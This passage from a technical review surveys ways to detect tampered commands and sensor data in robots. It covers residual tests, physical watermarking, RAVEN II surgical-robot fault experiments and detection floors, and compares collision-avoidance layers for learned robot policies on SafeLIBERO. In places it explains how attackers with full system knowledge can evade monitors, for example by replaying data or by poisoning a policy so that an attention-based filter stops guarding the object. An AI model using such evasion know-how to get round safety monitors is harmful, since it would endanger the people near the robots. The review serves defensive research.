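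The second setting used network traffic from a working US water utility with more than 100 controllers. The false alarms were therefore realistic, but the team had to calculate the effects of attacks instead of carrying them out. CUSUM again limited the damage better. A model that combined related signals also limited it better, provided the attacker controlled only one of them.

The third was a simulated power grid, which let the team test attacks on actuators that would have damaged the real plant's pumps. CUSUM did better than the stateless test except at settings that produced false alarms every few seconds. The choice of model mattered even more. A model that used both commands and measurements allowed about a tenth as much deviation as one that used only past measurements.

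Urbina and colleagues also found that actuators were harder to attack undetected than sensors. An attacker who controls a sensor can report exactly the value that keeps the residual below the threshold, while one who controls an actuator has to predict how the whole system will respond, including to disturbances. If the sensors haven't been compromised, the controller can also correct the error. In the grid simulation, the frequency deviated temporarily and then returned to normal when the controller had an integral term, which strengthens the correction for as long as an error persists. Without this term, the deviation lasted. The proportional-derivative servo loop described earlier has no integral term, so an altered torque could leave a robot's joint permanently off target.

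The evidence that a running total beats a stateless test is fairly strong across the three settings, but none of them involved a robot, so the size of the advantage may differ for robots. A robot arm that touches objects is probably harder to predict than a water tank, which would require higher thresholds.

### The same tests on a robot

Porter and colleagues tried such tests on a Segway robot driving down a 16-metre hallway. They compared a stateless test, CUSUM and a moving-average test, with false-alarm rates of 1%, 3% and 5% of time steps. The robot's controller took about 20 steps a second, so even the lowest rate meant one false alarm every five seconds on average.

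In the first attack, the researchers added random noise to the position measurements. At the 5% setting, CUSUM raised an alarm at 98–99% of steps and the stateless test at 69%. At the 1% setting, the rates were much closer, at 51–58% for CUSUM and 47% for the stateless test.

The second attack replaced the robot's measurements with those of a simulated robot following the same path. All three tests raised alarms at only 0–3% of steps, less often than in normal driving. The researchers suggest that the real robot's noise had more extreme values than the simulated noise, so the thresholds were too high to detect the attack. CUSUM raised almost no alarms, because a running total doesn't help if the false residuals are no larger than the real ones.

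### Attacks that leave the residual unchanged

A better test cannot make every attack detectable. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) characterises the attacks that no monitor can detect in a system with linear dynamics. An attack is undetectable if the system could have produced exactly the same measurements without it, from some starting state. The monitor then receives the same data in both cases, so no calculation can distinguish them.

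An attacker who controls all the commands and measurements and knows the robot's dynamics can move the robot at will while the measurements the monitor receives match the expected motion. Ueda and Blevins (2024), in *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks*, confirmed on a six-jointed FANUC industrial arm that an attacker who alters both commands and measurements can stay hidden. In some systems, an attacker needs to control fewer commands and measurements because part of the internal motion doesn't affect the measurements.

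These results depend on how much the attacker knows and controls, so one defense is to add a second detector that the attacker doesn't know about. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) uses a general forecasting model from Google to predict each sensor's next value from its history, with no training on the system itself. In a simulated power grid, this detector caught attacks designed to evade the usual physics-based test. But the paper assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the second detector, and one who does might design an attack to evade both.

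A sensor outside the attacker's control is a stronger defence, because it can work without secrecy. *ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed camera to film a real robot arm on a small assembly line, estimated the joint angles from the video, and compared them with the angles the robot reported. The researchers then replayed joint readings from a normal cycle while the gripper went too low by one of four distances, from 0.2 to 5 cm. The system detected all four deviations, and raised frequent alarms almost immediately even for the smallest.

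In that experiment, the detector raised false alarms on 0.5% of video frames, or about three per work cycle of 634 frames. The estimated angles were typically off by about 2.8°, far too much to reveal a 2 mm deviation directly. The detector still worked because it had learned the usual error at each moment of the cycle. That requires an arm that repeats the same motion, but an arm controlled by a learned policy may take a different path each time.

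### Physical watermarking

A physical watermark is a small, secret random signal that the controller adds to its commands. Genuine measurements contain the robot's response to the current watermark, so a check can detect a replayed recording, which contains the response to an old one. Amir and colleagues point out that this check requires access to the robot's internal control signals.

*Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) traces the idea to earlier work on replay attacks. The computer worm Stuxnet used such an attack in 2010 against centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them in a loop while it made the centrifuges spin too fast.

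In the simple position model, let e be the watermark and w the noise in the robot's motion. The next measurement is then

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + uₖ + eₖ + wₖ

The detector knows e and includes it in the prediction, so in normal operation the residual is just the noise w. Now suppose an attacker replays a recording in which the robot received the same commands u, but with an old watermark e′ and old noise w′. The residual becomes

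r = w′ + e′ − e

If σ_w and σ_e are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the noise and the watermark, the variance of the residual rises from σ_w² to σ_w² + 2σ_e². The average of the product r × e also changes, from 0 to −σ_e². The detector can test for both changes. For the second one to stand out at three times the usual sampling error, it needs about

n = 9 σ_w² / σ_e²

measurements. If the noise and the watermark are both 0.5 mm, that is 9 measurements, or about half a second at 20 a second. A watermark of 0.1 mm needs 225 measurements, or 11 seconds. Making the watermark five times smaller therefore makes detection 25 times slower.

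A larger watermark disturbs the robot more. If nothing corrected the errors, 100 random movements of about 0.5 mm would typically leave the hand 5 mm from its intended position. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) treats the choice of signal as a trade-off between control performance and detection, and gives an algorithm that finds the best signal while learning how the system behaves.

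Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that even if an attacker controls and coordinates every sensor, the distortion the sensors can add without detection has a long-run average power of zero. This does not rule out a brief attack, which may be enough to make an arm hit someone. The proof assumes that the dynamics are linear, the network is secure and the actuators are uncompromised.

On the Segway robot, Porter and colleagues applied the watermark test to windows of 20 to 30 steps. It raised an alarm at 95–100% of steps during the simulated-robot attack that the other tests had missed. The average position error rose from 2.6 to 5.1 cm. The extra 2.5 cm didn't matter in a hallway, but it could make a robot arm miss a cup.

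*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) extended watermarking to a learned controller that uses camera images. An equation for the next image is hard to write, so a neural network learned to predict a compressed version of it from the current image and the watermarked command. A second network adjusted the size of the watermark. In simulation, a robot arm reached for a target near a moving human arm. Partway through each attacked run, the attack replaced the live images with old ones.

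| Result | No watermark | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Replays detected only after they began | 0 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Clean runs with a false alarm | 0 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

The median delay before detection was 1.23 seconds, or about 37 actions. In a separate test, the system stopped the robot when it detected an attack with high confidence. The robot came within 3 cm of the human arm in 20 of 30 attacked runs without this stop, and in none with it. These results support the use of watermarks with learned controllers, but a false alarm in one of every five clean runs would exceed most alarm limits. Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the robot's position and speed sensors are trustworthy, and they have not yet tested the system on a physical robot.

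Watermarks stop working if the attacker can read them. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that adding test signals does not improve a monitor's ability to detect an attacker who knows everything about the system. Someone with full control of a robot's main computer, as in the Unitree G1 case, could read a watermark generated there. Malicious actuators also receive the watermark, because it is part of the command. *On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems* (2023) addresses this harder case, which earlier watermarking research mostly excluded.

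### The command used as the reference

Every test based on predicted motion assumes that the monitor received the correct command, so it misses any change made before then, such as the intruder's extra 2 mm in the earlier table. A watermark added at the controller doesn't help, because the robot responds to it normally.

Zhang and colleagues describe the same effect on the surgical robot. If an attacker changes the desired position before it reaches the servo loop, the servo follows the new target, and the difference between desired and measured position soon disappears. The more accurately the servo tracks its target, the harder it is to detect the change from this difference.

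A monitor can cover more of the command path by using the policy's original output as its reference, but it then has to account for every legitimate change to the command. For example, the constraint layer described earlier reduced a speed of 0.25 m/s to 0.14 m/s. At 20 actions a second, the policy commanded 12.5 mm of movement per action, but the hand moves only 7 mm. A monitor that didn't account for the constraint layer would calculate a residual of 5.5 mm and raise a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 6 mm would avoid the alarm but would also hide tampering of up to 6 mm per action.

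The monitor could instead run its own copy of the unit conversion and the constraint layer, starting from a command that the policy's computer has signed. Tampering between the signature and the motor would then produce a residual, as long as the sensor readings were reliable and the change was large enough to distinguish from noise. The monitor would still not detect a poisoned policy.

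## Experiments on a surgical robot

The most direct evidence on altered motor commands comes from RAVEN II, a two-armed surgical robot for research. Since 2015, researchers have changed its commands at several points between the operator's console and the motors, and tested which changes various checks detect. The robot suits this work because its software is open source and it doesn't operate on patients. Some of the experiments broke the cables that move the arms, so it would be unreasonable to run them on a hospital's robot.

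No learned policy controlled RAVEN II in these experiments, but a policy's output would pass through the same calculations, electronics and motors. The results are therefore relevant to the lower part of a policy's command path.

### How RAVEN II turns commands into motion

An operator at a console moves two handles, and the console sends the desired movements to the robot over a network. The robot's control software then repeats these steps 1,000 times a second:

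1. Work out the new target position for the tip of each instrument.
2. Use inverse kinematics to find the joint and motor positions that reach it.
3. Compare these with the measured motor positions and calculate a torque for each motor.
4. Check the torque commands against fixed limits.
5. Send the commands over USB to a circuit board, which passes them to the motor controllers.

If a command exceeds its limit in step 4, the software stops sending a regular "alive" signal to a separate safety processor, which then stops the robot and applies the brakes.

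The motors sit in the robot's base and move the joints through cables. The robot calculates the joint positions from measurements of the motors, so a stretched cable makes the calculated positions wrong. *Efficient Data-driven Joint-level Calibration of Cable-driven Surgical Robots* (Peng, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reports an average error of around 20 mm at the instrument's tip without calibration. An operator who sees the instrument through a camera can correct for this, but software that relies only on the reported positions can't.

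### Altered commands from the console

Early experiments concentrated on the network. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) altered commands on their way to the robot while engineering students used it to move rubber blocks between pegs. Of the five students who rated the difficulty of these tests, four appeared to notice the changes, but all five finished the task. They adapted within about 1.5 seconds, even when the changes completely inverted the arms' movements.

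The robot accepted any correctly formatted command, whoever had sent it. If an altered command would have moved the arm too far or too fast, the software limited the motor currents, which slowed the arm. It did not block smaller changes in position. Bonaci and colleagues recommended that any such robot on a public network should at least authenticate every message. Authentication would protect the network link but not the steps after it.

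### Faults after the built-in check

Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, introduced faults at 25 places in the control software and ran 2,146 tests on the physical robot. In most tests, the fault had no effect or the system crashed before it could record an effect. They also sorted the faults into scenarios. In nine of the 23 scenarios that involved the console's inputs or the control calculations, the built-in check stopped the robot. Six of the 23 led to unintended movements, collisions or broken cables.

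Faults introduced after the check were especially destructive. When the researchers put random values into the commands for the motor controllers, the arms jumped and cables broke. Each repair took almost an hour, so they repeated these tests only a few times.

The hardware had no check of its own for unsafe motor commands. The robot's original specification required the safety processor to monitor the motors and brakes, but the version the team tested didn't do this, so an assessment based on the specification would have overstated the robot's protection.

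*Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) showed that malicious software on the control computer could exploit the gap between steps 4 and 5. On the physical robot, altered commands made the arms jump by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds. The commands kept their normal format, and the circuit board passed them on without checking their integrity.

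Repeating the same check after the gap would catch only torques above the limit. *Safety-critical Cyber-physical Attacks* (Lin, Alemzadeh and colleagues, 2016) points out that an altered command can stay below the limit and still cause a dangerous movement. One reason is that the effect of a torque depends on how long it lasts. Without friction or corrections from the controller, an arm starting from rest moves a distance proportional to the torque times the square of the time. Half the maximum torque, applied for ten times as long, would therefore move the arm 50 times as far.

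### Predicting a movement before it happens

For this reason, the 2016 study also presented a detector that predicts the effect of each command before the motors receive it. At every step, it does the following:

1. Take the torque commands that the software is about to send.
2. Use a model of the motors and the first three joints to predict their positions 1 ms later.
3. Calculate the predicted motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed.
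4. Raise an alarm if all three exceed their thresholds.
5. After an alarm, either keep the robot in its previous safe state or stop it.

The model leaves out the other four joints because they mainly turn the instrument and have little effect on the position of its tip. The calculation takes 0.011 ms on average, about 1% of the 1 ms control cycle.

Alemzadeh and colleagues wanted to detect any command that would make the instrument's tip jump by more than 1 mm within 1 to 2 ms, a criterion based on feedback from surgeons. Such a jump requires a speed of at least 0.5 m/s. An instrument moving the wrong way at 0.05 m/s would be far below that speed but would be 5 cm off course after a second.

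The researchers set each threshold between the 99.8th and 99.9th percentiles of the values in 600 fault-free runs. If these percentiles refer to individual 1 ms steps, each variable would exceed its threshold once or twice a second in normal operation. Requiring all three variables to exceed their thresholds removes many of these false alarms, but the detector then misses a dangerous command if even one variable stays within its normal range.

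The researchers compared the detector with the robot's built-in check in two sets of runs. In the first set, they altered the operator's inputs after the control software had received them, and in the second, they altered the torque commands after the built-in check had run.

| Result | Altered operator inputs (1,925 runs) | Altered torque commands (1,361 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| True positives, predictive detector | 89.8% | 99.8% |
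| True positives, built-in check | 53.3% | 81.0% |
| False positives, predictive detector | 12.4% | 11.8% |
| False positives, built-in check | 7.7% | 4.6% |

Based on the published rates, about 445 of the 1,361 torque runs contained a dangerous jump. The predictive detector caught 84 jumps that the built-in check missed, but it also raised about 66 more false alarms. With altered operator inputs, it caught 152 jumps that the built-in check missed, missed 13 that the built-in check caught, and raised about 73 more false alarms.

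A false positive here is an alarm in a run without a dangerous jump. Some of these alarms may have flagged commands that the researchers had altered harmlessly. Such alarms still count as errors because the detector tests whether a command is dangerous.

All these runs were simulated, although the paper's abstract describes the results as coming from experiments on the robot. The team repeated some representative tests on the physical robot to check that it behaved like the simulation. The simulated arm apparently followed the same equations as the detector's model, which would have made its movements unusually easy to predict.

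In a separate test, the researchers ran the model alongside the real robot. The predicted joint positions were off by an average of 1.0° and 1.4° for the two rotating joints and 1.3 mm for the sliding one. Errors that build up slowly matter less to a detector that looks only 1 ms ahead, but the false-positive rate on real hardware is unknown. The researchers also report false positives per run, which doesn't show how often a surgeon would face a false alarm, and each alarm can stop the robot mid-operation.

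The simulations also showed roughly how quickly a check has to react. The controller corrected small errors in the torque commands, so they affected the arm's position only if they lasted longer than 64 ms. A check would have less time to catch larger errors.

The detector should run as close to the motors as possible, to narrow the gap between checking a command and using it. On RAVEN II, the last computer before the motor controllers is the USB board's 8-bit chip, which has 128 KB of memory and may be too weak for the calculation. The researchers suggest adding a separate trusted hardware module.

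### Judging a movement by the task

A detector of sudden jumps misses smooth movements that are wrong for the task. In *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020) trained one neural network to recognise the current step of a task, such as reaching for a block or dropping it. Other networks then classified the motion as normal or abnormal for that step.

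The researchers simulated RAVEN II moving a block to a container and altered the gripper's angle and position in 651 runs. The robot dropped the block by mistake in 392 of them and failed to release it in 106. Taking the current step of the task into account raised the detector's AUC from 0.74 to 0.86.

It also delayed the alarm, which came an average of 1.7 seconds after the error, compared with 0.46 seconds for a version that ignored the steps. The detector raised an alarm in advance for only 28% of the errors. In a separate test that supplied the correct steps, the networks flagged about 13% of safe data samples, so an operator would need further software to combine the results before raising an alarm.

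This detector comes closer than the predictive one to checking whether the robot does the task correctly. However, every demonstration of the block task followed the same sequence of steps. A learned policy that can carry out many instructions in different orders would be harder to judge this way.

### The smallest deviation a detector can find

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published measurements of how large a deviation has to be before a detector can find it. They took public recordings of RAVEN II in normal operation and inserted deviations at three points:

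- the desired pose, before inverse kinematics
- the motor torque, after the built-in check
- the reported joint position, on its way back to the control software

They also varied how the deviation changed over time. A step appears suddenly and stays, a ramp grows steadily, and noise changes randomly from frame to frame. They looked for abrupt changes within 227 ms windows and for slow drift over six-hour sessions. For comparison, they took 1 mm at the instrument's tip as the largest clinically acceptable deviation.

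Their detection floor is the smallest deviation for which the AUC reaches 0.9. They first measured it for two simple signals. The tracking error is the difference between the desired joint position q_d and the reported position q̂:

e = q_d − q̂

The arm follows its target with a short delay, so the software has to line up the two positions in time before subtracting them. This correction alone reduced the normal variation in the tracking error by 55–70%.

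The other signal is a residual that compares the change in reported position, Δq̂, with the motor torque τ:

r = Δq̂ − (aτ + b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to normal data. The two signals detect different changes:

| Signal | Altered desired pose | Altered motor torque | Altered position report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 2.85 mm | 0.53 mm | 1.35 mm |
| Torque residual | Not detected | Not detected if the log records the torque actually applied | 0.81 mm |

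The torque residual can't reveal a false target because the motor produces the torque needed to reach it, so the motion still matches the torque. A false position report breaks this match because it changes the reported motion without a corresponding change in torque.

### Why accurate control hides a false target

The tracking error is much less sensitive to an altered desired pose than to an altered torque because, as described earlier, the servo soon catches up with a false target. As a rough model, if someone shifts the target by a distance m, the tracking error shrinks according to

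e(t) = m × e^(−t/T)

where T describes how slowly the controller responds. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the slowest of the three joints covers 90% of the distance in 26 ms, which gives a T of about 11 ms. After a 2 mm shift, the error starts at 2 mm, falls to 0.2 mm after 26 ms and to 0.02 mm after 52 ms. Its average over a 227 ms window is only about 0.1 mm.

A controller that responds twice as fast would halve this average to 0.05 mm, although the instrument would still end up 2 mm from where it should be.

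An altered torque pushes the arm away from its target, so the tracking error lasts as long as the deviation does. The 0.53 mm floor rests on the assumption that the controller doesn't compensate for the extra torque, but the 2016 simulations showed that RAVEN II's controller does. A real deviation would therefore probably be briefer and harder to detect.

If a fault or an attacker changes a learned policy's output before it reaches the servo, the result resembles the case in which the desired pose was altered. The floor for that case is 2.85 mm, almost three times the clinical tolerance.

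### Detection floors and false alarms

Zhang and colleagues also trained a neural network to score each window using 19 signals, including joint positions and torques. The network detected much smaller deviations by the AUC criterion. To check that it wasn't reacting to a side effect of the editing, they labelled windows as attacked but set the deviation to zero. The AUC fell to 0.503, which is chance level.

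| Pattern | Position reports, AUC of 0.9 | Commands, AUC of 0.9 | Position reports, fixed alarm budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.14 mm | 0.29 mm | No floor |
| Ramp | 1.30 mm | No floor | No floor |
| Noise | 0.03 mm | No floor | No floor |

A step is easier to detect than a ramp because a step makes its whole change in a single frame. The smallest detectable ramp adds up to 0.174° at the joint over 30 frames, or only about 0.006° per frame. In normal operation, the part of the joint's motion that torque doesn't explain varies by about 0.11° per frame.

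The small floors in the first two columns were calculated without an alarm threshold, so they set no limit on false alarms. When the researchers fixed such a limit, none of the floors for position reports held. The detailed results contradict the abstract's suggestion that the detector can find steps well below 1 mm at an alarm rate acceptable in surgery.

At the 15,850 decisions an hour mentioned earlier, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would still give about 16 false alarms an hour, and even 0.01% would give about six over a four-hour operation.

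An AUC of 0.9 is far from enough for such low rates. Suppose the scores of clean and attacked windows follow bell curves of the same width. An AUC of 0.9 then means that the average attacked window scores 1.8 standard deviations above the average clean one. Limiting false alarms to one an hour requires a threshold 3.8 standard deviations above the clean average, which only about 2% of attacked windows would exceed. The detector would almost certainly miss a step that affects only one window.

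There is also too little clean data to measure such low rates reliably. Peng and colleagues, who recorded the dataset that Zhang's team used for these tests, report that it includes seven 20-minute runs of random movement, or 140 minutes in total. A detector with one false alarm an hour would produce only two or three in that time.

The figure of 15,850 decisions an hour may be wrong. It assumes a sampling rate of 660 frames a second, but Peng and colleagues report that they recorded the robot's state at 30. The dataset's documentation, *Data-driven calibration of RAVEN-II surgical robot with ground truth joint positions* (2024), also gives a rate of around 30. At that rate, each window would cover about 5 seconds instead of 227 ms, and the detector would make about 720 decisions an hour. A false-positive rate of 1% would then mean about seven false alarms an hour instead of 160.

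That would be more manageable, but the detector would take much longer to respond. The controller's estimated delay would increase in the same proportion, from 26 ms to more than half a second. The floors in millimetres would stay the same, because they depend on the recorded positions, not the time between them.

### Slow drift

Ordinary wear can cause a larger deviation than many of these simulated attacks. During six hours of operation with a 500 g load, the reported position of RAVEN II's first joint drifted 0.8° from the true one as the cable stretched. This is about 6 mm at the instrument's tip, by Zhang and colleagues' conversion.

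The window-based detector can't detect a change as slow as the cable drift. The slowest ramp it can detect is 0.174° in 227 ms, or 0.77° per second, and the drift is about 20,000 times slower. If the threshold were low enough to detect the drift, normal motion would set off the alarm continuously.

The researchers therefore added an hourly test. An external sensor on the joint gives the true position, and subtracting the reported position gives the error e₁. The test compares this error with d, the difference between the reported positions of two other motors. These motors appear to share a cable path, so when the cable stretches, both numbers change together:

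e₁ = a × d + b

Software fits a and b to the first three hourly readings, then checks whether later readings follow the same line. If the error changes without a matching change in d, the cause is probably something other than the cable, such as a false position report. The test detected deviations of 0.65 mm.

The evidence for this test is limited because each session provides only six readings and the researchers tried it on only one joint. The slope a changed by only 6% between a loaded and an unloaded session, which supports the idea that the cable links the two numbers. The offset b changed by 0.121°, or about 0.9 mm at the tip, so the test needs recalibrating for each session. An attacker who knows the relationship and controls both signals can evade the test.

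It also requires a sensor that the robot doesn't normally have. Peng and colleagues explain that sterilisation and complex wiring make it difficult and costly to put sensors directly on the joints. They attached theirs temporarily to collect calibration data.

### Limits of the recordings

Zhang's team simulated false position reports by editing recorded positions and leaving all the other data unchanged, rather than by tampering with a running robot. On a running robot, the controller would react to the false position and move the arm, which would change the torques and later positions. Edited recordings can't show whether this reaction would make the tampering easier or harder to detect.

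The recordings don't show where the arm would have gone under altered commands, so the researchers estimated it. They fitted a model of the servo to the recorded motion and used it to calculate the response to a false target. The model passed several checks. For example, a good position controller should eventually move the arm by the full amount commanded, and the model's responses were within about 1% of this for all three joints. But these checks used data from normal operation, and an abrupt false command may produce motion unlike anything in the recordings.

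It's also unclear how well the results apply to surgery. Zhang and colleagues describe the recordings as teleoperated, meaning a person controlled the robot. They suggest that ramps in the commands were undetectable because they resembled an operator's changes of posture, and that hand tremor masked the noise. But Peng and colleagues describe a robot following predefined zigzag paths and random trajectories. If no human hand guided the robot, these explanations can't account for the results.

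Zhang and colleagues consider early detection most valuable for autonomous robots, because no surgeon is there to notice a wrong movement. They have not yet tested their detectors on autonomous surgery. The recordings contain no motion from a learned policy, so the detection floors and false-alarm rates could be quite different for a robot controlled by such a policy.

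## Trials of constraint layers on learned policies

Researchers have also tested constraint layers on robots controlled by learned policies, mostly in simulation. The proofs described earlier assume that the layer has accurate obstacle positions. In most of these trials, software estimated those positions from camera images, so the results show how much protection remains when the positions are only approximate.

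### The SafeLIBERO benchmark

In LIBERO's tasks, the arm rarely comes near anything it could knock over, so Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, which adds an obstacle such as a wine bottle, a mug or a book to 16 of them. A simulated Franka arm might have to put a bowl on a plate without disturbing the bottle. The tasks come from four groups: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Long tasks have two parts, such as putting two items in a basket.

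Each task has one version with the obstacle next to the target object and another with the obstacle across the arm's path. With 50 random arrangements of each version, the benchmark has 1,600 episodes.

The benchmark's code records a collision if the obstacle moves more than 1 mm, and the collision-avoidance rate is the share of episodes without a collision. This threshold is strict, but Agarwal found that an unfiltered policy typically pushed the obstacle about 15 cm, so most of its collisions were more than light touches.

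The task success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot finishes within the time limit, which is 15 seconds for most tasks and 27.5 seconds for Long ones. A collision doesn't end the episode, so a robot can knock over the bottle and still succeed.

### How AEGIS corrects an action

AEGIS, the layer that Hu and colleagues tested on this benchmark, works in six steps:

1. A vision-language model receives a camera image and the instruction, and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
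2. A detector finds that object in the image and draws a box around it.
3. Software uses depth readings to turn the pixels in the box into points in space, and merges the points from two cameras.
4. It removes points outside the workspace, discards the 20% farthest from the centre, and keeps the largest cluster.
5. It fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points.
6. Before each action, a barrier function compares this ellipsoid with another one around the hand, and a quadratic program finds the safe command nearest to the policy's own.

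Only the last step repeats during the episode, and it takes 0.356 ms, or about 2% of the control cycle. The earlier steps are much slower. On a laptop, Agarwal measured 1.1 seconds for naming the obstacle and 0.46 seconds for detecting it with similar software.

When a full command moves the hand straight towards an obstacle along one axis, the layer slows it only within the last 2 cm. This is because the layer's gain is 10 per second, which caps the speed towards the obstacle at ten times the margin, and a full command along one axis moves the hand at 0.2 m/s. Agarwal fitted ellipsoids in much the same way and found that their centres were typically off by 2.1 cm. An error of that size in the wrong direction could remove the whole braking distance, although the hand's ellipsoid includes some padding.

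### What AEGIS achieved

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with π0.5, a later model in the π series. In one set of runs the policy could move the hand but not turn it, and in the other it could do both.

| Policy | Collision avoidance (%) | Task success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, translation only | 18.7 | 50.9 |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, translation only | 77.9 | 68.1 |
| π0.5, full action space | 17.1 | 57.8 |
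| π0.5 with AEGIS, full action space | 68.9 | 67.5 |

Task success rose along with safety because a fallen obstacle often hid the target or got in the way. The robot still hit the obstacle in 22% of episodes with translation only and 31% with the full action space. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions mainly to the vision software, which sometimes picked the wrong object, got its position wrong or removed too many of its points. Occasionally an unprotected part of the arm hit the obstacle.

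They also plot the margin that AEGIS calculated as the hand approached an obstacle, and the margin stayed positive throughout. A positive margin is weak evidence of safety, as the example of the misplaced glass showed.

Agarwal later ran the published AEGIS code with a different vision-language model for naming obstacles. The robot avoided a collision in 69.3% of episodes, close to the original 68.9%, so the main result seems reliable. Agarwal also found that AEGIS raised the share of episodes in which the robot finished the task without a collision from 15% to 50%.

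### Finding obstacles through the policy's attention

AEGIS doesn't update the obstacle's position during an episode, so it can't follow an obstacle that moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, which updates obstacle positions before every action. It segments the camera image into objects and treats all of them as obstacles except the one the policy is reaching for.

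To find the target, KNOWS reads the policy's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image influences the output. The researchers found that a single attention head (one of many parallel units that compute these weights) reliably picks out the target. Reading it takes only 0.8 ms, but segmentation and the other steps bring the total to 49 ms per action on a powerful workstation, which barely fits into the 50 ms between actions.

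On the two standard versions of SafeLIBERO, the unfiltered policy hit something in 82% of episodes on average, and KNOWS reduced this to 27%. A simpler filter, which received the obstacle's exact starting position from the simulator, reduced it to 21%. But when the obstacle moved during the episode, that filter's collision rate was 71%, compared with 27% for KNOWS.

This design makes the layer depend on the policy it is supposed to restrain. If someone poisoned the training data so that the policy reached for a glass, the policy's attention would probably move to the glass too. KNOWS would then stop treating the glass as an obstacle. AEGIS doesn't have this weakness, because a separate model identifies the obstacle.

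### Placing constraints inside action generation

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) presents software that corrects actions while the policy is still producing them. The policy, π0.5, usually takes ten steps to refine random noise into a chunk of ten actions. After each step, the software predicts the hand's path over the whole chunk. If the path comes too close to an obstacle, the software makes the smallest correction that restores a safe distance, and the policy refines the corrected chunk. The robot can therefore begin a detour several actions before it reaches the obstacle.

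Each correction takes less than a millisecond. The method achieved 82.8% collision avoidance and 81.6% task success, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS with translation only. But the comparison favours the new method, which got obstacle positions from the simulator while AEGIS estimated them from images. In one of Agarwal's tests with moving obstacles, exact positions and shapes lowered the collision rate by 4 percentage points, so better information could explain most of the 5-point gain in avoidance.

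The method also seems to have had more time, which may account for some of its higher success rate. On one Object task, its episodes averaged 484 steps, while AEGIS had a limit of 300 steps on Object tasks.

The check finishes before the chunk leaves the policy's computer, so it can't correct a command that someone alters on the network. A layer like AEGIS could run on the robot's controller instead.

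### Protecting more of the arm

Agarwal's layer guards the wrist and forearm as well as the hand. It also follows a moving obstacle by tracking small patches of the camera image. The tracker updates the obstacle's position every fifth action and takes about 3 ms.

With a stationary obstacle, the wider coverage reduced collisions from 31.3% to 25.2%. Agarwal then tested the complete system under six conditions, five of them with an obstacle moving at 5 cm per second:

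| System | Collisions (%) | Task success (%) | Success without a collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 65.6 | 62.9 | 29.4 |
| AEGIS | 35.7 | 62.6 | 44.9 |
| Agarwal's layer | 27.3 | 61.4 | 50.4 |

The layer had significantly fewer collisions than AEGIS, but the difference in the last column could be due to chance. In six of 624 episodes under one condition, the vision-language model gave the obstacle a plausible but wrong name, and the layer guarded a different object. The overall collision rate was the same as with the correct name, so the failure could not have been detected from that rate alone.

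### Planning around obstacles beforehand

All these layers adjust motions the policy proposes. *CarryOn* (2026) goes a little further and describes a shield that predicts how the gripper and any object it carries will move over a whole chunk of actions. The robot executes only the actions before the first unsafe one, or retreats slightly if the first action is unsafe.

*SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) plans a route before the arm moves. A language model receives images with boxes around the target and the obstacle, and proposes waypoints. Separate code rejects any route that passes within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it, and the model then proposes another. Another step chooses which side to grasp the object from, and a VLA controls the arm only for the last 3 cm.

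With GPT-6 Astra as the planner, the system achieved 91.9% collision avoidance and 81.2% task success. Without the route and grasp checks, the same model with the same skills achieved 34.4% and 50.0%. Its written reasoning mentioned the obstacle and the rule against touching it, but its plans often did not account for them. Checking the plans in ordinary code made a large difference, as it did in the smart-lock study.

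### Comparing the designs

The table gives each system's results with stationary obstacles, before and after adding its protection. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over the two standard versions of the benchmark.

| System | Source of obstacle positions | Collision avoidance (%) | Task success (%) | Added computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, full action space | Simulated cameras, at the start | 17.1 → 68.9 | 57.8 → 67.5 | 0.36 ms per action |
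| Park and colleagues | Simulated cameras, every action | 17.7 → 72.6 | 56.4 → 69.3 | 49 ms per action |
| English and colleagues | The simulator | 18.7 → 82.8 | 50.9 → 81.6 | Under 1 ms per correction |
| Agarwal | Simulated cameras, every fifth action | 16.6 → 73.0 | 60.0 → 60.3 | 2 ms per action, plus 3 ms every fifth |
| Xu and colleagues | Simulated cameras | 34.4 → 91.9 | 50.0 → 81.2 | A language model's planning time |

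Collision avoidance improves greatly in every row, and three teams measured similar rates for the unfiltered policy. The ranking of the systems is much less certain because the tests differed. Xu and colleagues allowed 900 steps per episode, while AEGIS was allowed 300 or 550. Park and colleagues counted contact with any object other than the target, while the other teams used the benchmark's 1 mm rule for a single obstacle.

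The figures also cover only one kind of harm. *WAtcher* (2026) reports that a collision layer that knew the exact geometry of the scene cut the number of trials with unwanted contact from 52 to 11 of 400. The number in which an object lost its support fell only from 56 to 49. A barrier function that measures distance from an obstacle doesn't represent loss of support.

### Lower success on long tasks

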